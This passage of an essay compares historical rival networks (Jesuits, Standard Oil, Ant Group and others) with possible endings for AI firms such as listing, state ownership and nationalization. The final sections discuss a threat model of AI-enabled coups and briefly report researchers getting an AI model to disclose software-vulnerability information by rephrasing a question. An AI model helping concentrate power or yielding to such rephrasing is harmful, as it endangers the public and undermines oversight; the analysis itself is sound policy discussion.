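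Portugal moved first. Its chief minister, the future Marquis of Pombal, implicated the Jesuits in a 1758 attempt to kill the king and deported about a thousand of them in 1759.

The Jesuits' downfall in France began with the debts of Antoine Lavalette, who ran their mission in Martinique and had built a large business on sugar plantations worked by slaves. He went bankrupt after the British captured ships carrying his goods. When his creditors sued the whole order, the Jesuits appealed to the Parlement of Paris, a high court full of their enemies. In 1761 it made them pay, and then it examined their constitution. Louis XV offered to protect the French Jesuits if they accepted a French superior, but they refused, and he dissolved the order in France in 1764.

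Spain's king expelled the Jesuits in 1767. His officials opened sealed orders on April 2, surrounded the Jesuit houses and marched the priests to waiting ships. The planners had copied the surprise Philip IV of France used against the Templars, and one of them had written a treatise on the Templars twenty years earlier. Naples and Parma followed. The Catholic courts then pressed the papacy until Clement XIV abolished the order everywhere in July 1773.

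But neither Frederick II of Prussia nor Catherine II of Russia was Catholic, and both wanted to keep the Jesuits' schools. They refused to publish the pope's decree, and Catherine let the Jesuits train new members. In 1814, after the French Revolution and Napoleon had overturned several of the monarchies that had expelled them, Pius VII restored the order worldwide, and in 2013 a Jesuit became pope.

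### Standard Oil, 1911

John D. Rockefeller founded Standard Oil in Ohio in 1870. Within about ten years it refined roughly 90 percent of America's oil. It bought out competitors, and railways secretly gave it rebates because they wanted its steady freight. In 1881 the journalist Henry Demarest Lloyd accused the company of manipulating the Pennsylvania legislature.

Standard Oil used the gaps between states' laws to grow. Ohio did not let one company own others elsewhere, so in 1882 the owners handed their shares to a group of trustees. Ohio's supreme court ordered the local company out of this trust in 1892. The owners eventually moved everything to a holding company in New Jersey, which had changed its law to attract such firms.

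Only the federal government could close that gap. It sued in 1906 under the Sherman Act, the antitrust law of 1890, and in May 1911 the Supreme Court upheld an order that split Standard Oil into 34 companies. By then new competitors, many of them in Texas, had already cut Standard's share of refining to about two thirds. Shareholders received stock in every piece, and the stock soon rose in price, making Rockefeller richer than before. Two of the largest pieces, later named Exxon and Mobil, merged in 1999.

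### Ant Group, from 2020

Alibaba started Alipay in 2004 so that online buyers and sellers who didn't trust each other could trade. China's state banks had little interest in such small payments. In 2013 the business that became Ant Group added a savings fund that paid more than a bank account, and the banks lost deposits. By 2020 Ant had about a billion users and had arranged some 1.7 trillion yuan of consumer loans. Ant chose the borrowers, but banks and other investors supplied about 98 percent of the money and bore most of the losses. Regulators therefore had good reason to worry even before Jack Ma criticized them in a speech that October.

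Jack Ma gave his speech on October 24, 2020, and accused Chinese banks of thinking like pawnshops. On November 3 the Shanghai exchange suspended Ant's share sale, two days before trading was due to begin. Over the next three years regulators made Ant reorganize under the central bank's supervision and cut back its lending, and state-backed investors took shares in its consumer-loan business. Ma gave up control in January 2023, when his voting share fell from more than half to about 6 percent. That July Ant paid a fine of 7.1 billion yuan. It also offered to buy back shares at a price that valued the company at roughly $79 billion, about a quarter of what investors had expected in 2020.

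Ant still processes payments for hundreds of millions of people. The state kept the service and took away the founder's control of it.

### Eleven endings compared

| Network | What it controlled | What it lacked | Time as a rival to rulers | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papacy | Belief, church courts, bishops | Enough soldiers of its own | 1075 to 1648, about 570 years | Rulers absorbed its powers; the church survived |
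| Knights Templar | Estates, deposits, royal finance | Troops in France, friends | 1139 to 1307, about 170 years | Suppression |
| Hanseatic League | Northern European trade | Anyone who could bind its members | 1370 to 1669, about 300 years | Displacement by sovereign states |
| Medici | Credit, and links between Florence's families | Borrowers who repaid | 1433 to 1434, one year | Takeover of the state; the bank collapsed in 1494 |
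| Jesuits | Schools, royal confessors, missions | A Catholic protector, once the kings agreed | 1606 to 1773, about 170 years | Suppression; restoration in 1814 |
| Dutch East India Company | Spices, Asian territory | Income to cover its administration | 1621 to 1800, about 180 years | Bankruptcy; the state took its possessions |
| English East India Company | Indian taxes, an army | Cash in a crisis, a majority in Parliament | 1757 to 1858, about 100 years | Absorption by stages |
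| German Social Democrats | Votes, dues, newspapers | The army's loyalty | 1878 to 1918, 40 years | Entry into government; suppression from 1933 to 1945 |
| Standard Oil | Most oil refining | Public sympathy | About 1880 to 1911, 30 years | Break-up |
| Bolsheviks | A disciplined party, then the main soviets | A majority of voters | March to November 1917, eight months | Takeover of the state |
| Ant Group | Payments, consumer credit | Courts that could restrain the state | 2013 to 2020, seven years | Subordination to the state; still private |

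The starting dates are arguable. The Templars' date is the year the pope exempted them from other authorities, and the Jesuits' is the year Venice banned them.

Armed followers mattered most to the networks that took over a state. Florence's oligarchs lost in 1434 because their supporters drifted away while the Medici's showed up. The East India Company had its own army, but this did not save it when Parliament passed a law transferring its soldiers to the Crown.

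Popular loyalty did little to prevent attacks on networks, but it helped them recover. The early church outlasted three hostile emperors, and the Jesuits and the German Social Democrats returned because enough people still wanted them. Hardly anyone campaigned to bring back the Templars or reunite Standard Oil.

Networks were in danger when rulers could simply take what they needed from them, and safer when rulers needed a service that the network's own people had to keep performing. Philip IV wanted the Templars' money, which he could seize without keeping the order. British ministers wanted yearly payments and someone to run Bengal, and they would have lost both if the East India Company had collapsed. Catherine II wanted the Jesuits to keep teaching.

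How completely these networks were suppressed depended mostly on whether rulers agreed to act against them. The Templars fell almost everywhere because the pope ordered every king to act. The Jesuits survived because two rulers did not join in, and Standard Oil outlasted Ohio's court order because New Jersey wanted its business.

These eleven cases can suggest what to look for in each possible ending for AI firms, but they cannot show how likely each ending is. They are all famous, and networks that ended dramatically are more likely to become famous. The Hospitallers were as rich, as international and as exempt from royal authority as the Templars, but they inherited the Templars' land and still exist as the Order of Malta. Perhaps they survived because they were conquering Rhodes when Philip moved against the Templars, which gave them a territory and a purpose, or because they did not run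 his treasury, but one case is too few to tell.

### Listed and regulated

Anthropic completed its share sale on November 19, 2026. It raised a record $81.3 billion, and its market value briefly passed $2 trillion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). SpaceX, which owns xAI, had raised $75 billion in June.

A listed company has to publish regular accounts, and investors can sue it for misleading them. In Mann's terms this is institutionalization, the mildest ending a state could hope for. Ordinary shareholders will not have much say over Anthropic, because the founders' company keeps just over half the votes. But a listing gives savers a reason to oppose anything that hurts the company. Nvidia, Alphabet, Microsoft and a few other technology companies already make up more than 40 percent of the value of the S&P 500, the main American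 share index, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026). Members of Parliament who owned East India stock protected the Company in much the same way, and today's pension fund members far outnumber them.

### The state as shareholder

Government ownership has had support from both ends of American politics. In June 2026, President Trump told reporters, "You make them a partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). The government already holds shares in more than a dozen companies. It got them through the Defense Production Act, the CHIPS Act (a law that subsidizes chip making) and the conversion of loans, according to the American Action Forum. Sam Altman's 5 percent plan would also apply to the other leading firms, according to a July report (Moon, 2026,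 *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*).

Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would take ten times as much. Certain AI companies would make a one-time transfer of half their shares to a public fund with a seven-member commission, and the government would get votes and board seats. The fund would pay dividends to the public and, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), provide money for needs such as housing. The Congressional Research Service says companies or their shareholders might challenge the law as unconstitutional. At Anthropic, even half the stock would not outvote the founders' company unless the law also overrode Anthropic's charter.

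A government that owns shares in a company gains when the company grows, as Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) points out. The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders (not the senator) suspect that this is why AI executives are so open to government ownership. They argue in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* that executives expect to gain more through favourable policy than they give up. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, similarly sees the executives' offers as possible insurance against regulation and Chinese competition. There is a precedent in the East India Company, which Parliament rescued when it owed the government yearly payments.

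### Nationalization

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (August 2026), Schneier and Sanders proposed that the government take over the two companies if they fail. The companies' research would go to public laboratories overseen by Congress, and their data centers would operate like water or electricity utilities, under local or regional ownership. Shareholders would get no bailout, and salaries would fall to civil service levels. Schneier and Sanders expect the companies to fail because each model costs a great deal to train and loses its value within months, while open and Chinese competitors give away models only a few months behind.

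Three months later, investors valued Anthropic at more than a trillion dollars, so the condition has not been met. But a high valuation doesn't show that a company is profitable, and the proposal could still become relevant. Its weak point is that the fact used to support it also counts against it, because if free models are nearly as good, it is not clear why taxpayers should buy the companies. One reader of Schneier's blog answered that somebody would buy the pieces anyway, and others did not trust the present government to run AI for the public good. Lower salaries would also drive away many of the researchers who make the companies worth having.

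Others want the state to step in because they think the companies are too strong. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), replies that every major technological revolution has produced such calls. The US government took over the telephone system in 1918, during the First World War, and gave it back a year later. Khanna (2026), in *Who should own AI?*, would rather the state be a referee than the main player.

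A government might be able to take control of an AI firm without buying the whole company. The US Constitution lets the government take private property, including shares, if it pays just compensation. Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, points out that two special shares, one held by the trust and one by the founders, control Anthropic but give no claim on its profits. The government could perhaps take just those two for far less than the company is worth. Porcaro also expects that this would lead to lawsuits, that the court would be sceptical and that engineers would leave.

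The discount may be smaller than it looks, because buyers of ordinary companies often pay a fifth or more above the market price to gain control, and a fifth of $2 trillion is $400 billion. A president who acted without Congress would also face a 1952 precedent. Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court made him return them within two months.

The companies have helped make the case for seizure. Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*), and politicians can quote that warning. A draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence.

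The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* treats the bill as contingency planning. It predicts a more gradual process, which it calls soft nationalization, in which the government first requires information about models, then sets conditions for releasing them, then brings the laboratories into classified work. Outright seizure would come only if those steps failed or a crisis struck, such as a catastrophic cyberattack or a Chinese breakthrough. The firms would end up much like weapons makers, privately owned but closely tied to the state. On the evidence of 2026, this is the most likely way for the state to take charge, and it resembles what happened to the East India Company between 1784 and 1833. China has even less need to seize its laboratories, because it can already steer them and a takeover might drive away the engineers it depends on.

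### Break-up, bankruptcy and free models

No AI developer has a market share close to Standard Oil's 90 percent, so antitrust authorities would do better to target the ties between companies, for example by asking a court to make Amazon, Microsoft or Nvidia sell its shares in competing laboratories. AI has so far weakened the case for breaking up Google. In September 2025 a federal judge who had found that Google illegally monopolized search refused to make it sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI companies had become serious competitors.

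Financial collapse has more precedents. The Congressional Research Service compares the AI boom with America's canal mania of the 1830s, Britain's railway mania of the 1840s and the dot-com boom. Many investors lost their money, but most of the railways stayed in use under new owners. If OpenAI or Anthropic failed, the obvious buyers of its models and data-center leases would be Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The compute alliance would outlast the firm, but older companies would control it.

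Schneier and Sanders expect that cheap open models could ruin the AI laboratories without any government's help. But customers have so far kept paying for the best models, and Anthropic's revenue grew very fast in 2026 even though good free models were available. Government intervention might change that. The Cairo Review argues that if Washington can suddenly restrict access to an American model, as it did in June, foreign customers have a reason to choose a Chinese one that they can run themselves. Free models still need chips, though, so data center owners would keep a good deal of power.

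### Whether AI removes the need for followers

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) argues that AI could end the historical pattern in which anyone who wanted power needed many people to cooperate. Soldiers can refuse to fire and clerks can leak documents, and the leader then has to give way, as Russia's tsar did when his garrison mutinied in 1917. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and clerks, a handful of people could hold power without persuading anyone else.

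This is a serious argument about a future technology, but present AI firms remain very exposed to defection. OpenAI's board gave way in 2023 because the company's staff threatened to leave. In June 2026 Amazon, a business partner of Anthropic, turned on it. Amazon's researchers reportedly got Anthropic's Fable model to reveal information about software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question, and took this to the White House, which then restricted the model. Fortune (2026) found this strange, because Amazon owns part of Anthropic, which accounted for more than half of Amazon's record profits in the previous quarter.

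Frontier AI firms are also vulnerable because they depend on physical equipment. Christians could meet in private houses, and the Jesuits could keep teaching under a Russian empress. A frontier AI firm needs buildings full of chips that use as much electricity as a city. Police can easily find such a building and a power company can switch it off, which would take far fewer officials than Philip IV needed to arrest the Templars in 1307. Governments can also cut off the supply of new chips, which come from a few factories. Someone could smuggle out a copy of a model on a few hard drives, but they would still need such buildings to serve millions of customers or train its successor.

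Cutting power to a company's data centers would work well if the company turned on its own government, provided that officials noticed in time and that the shutdown would not cripple the government too. It wouldn't help if the government and the company were on the same side, because then nobody with authority would want to do it.

Automating research would also weaken one of a company's best defences. Porcaro warns that a government that seized a laboratory now would risk losing its researchers. If AI did most of the research, their departure would matter much less, and the state could take the whole business almost as easily as Philip took the Templars' money.
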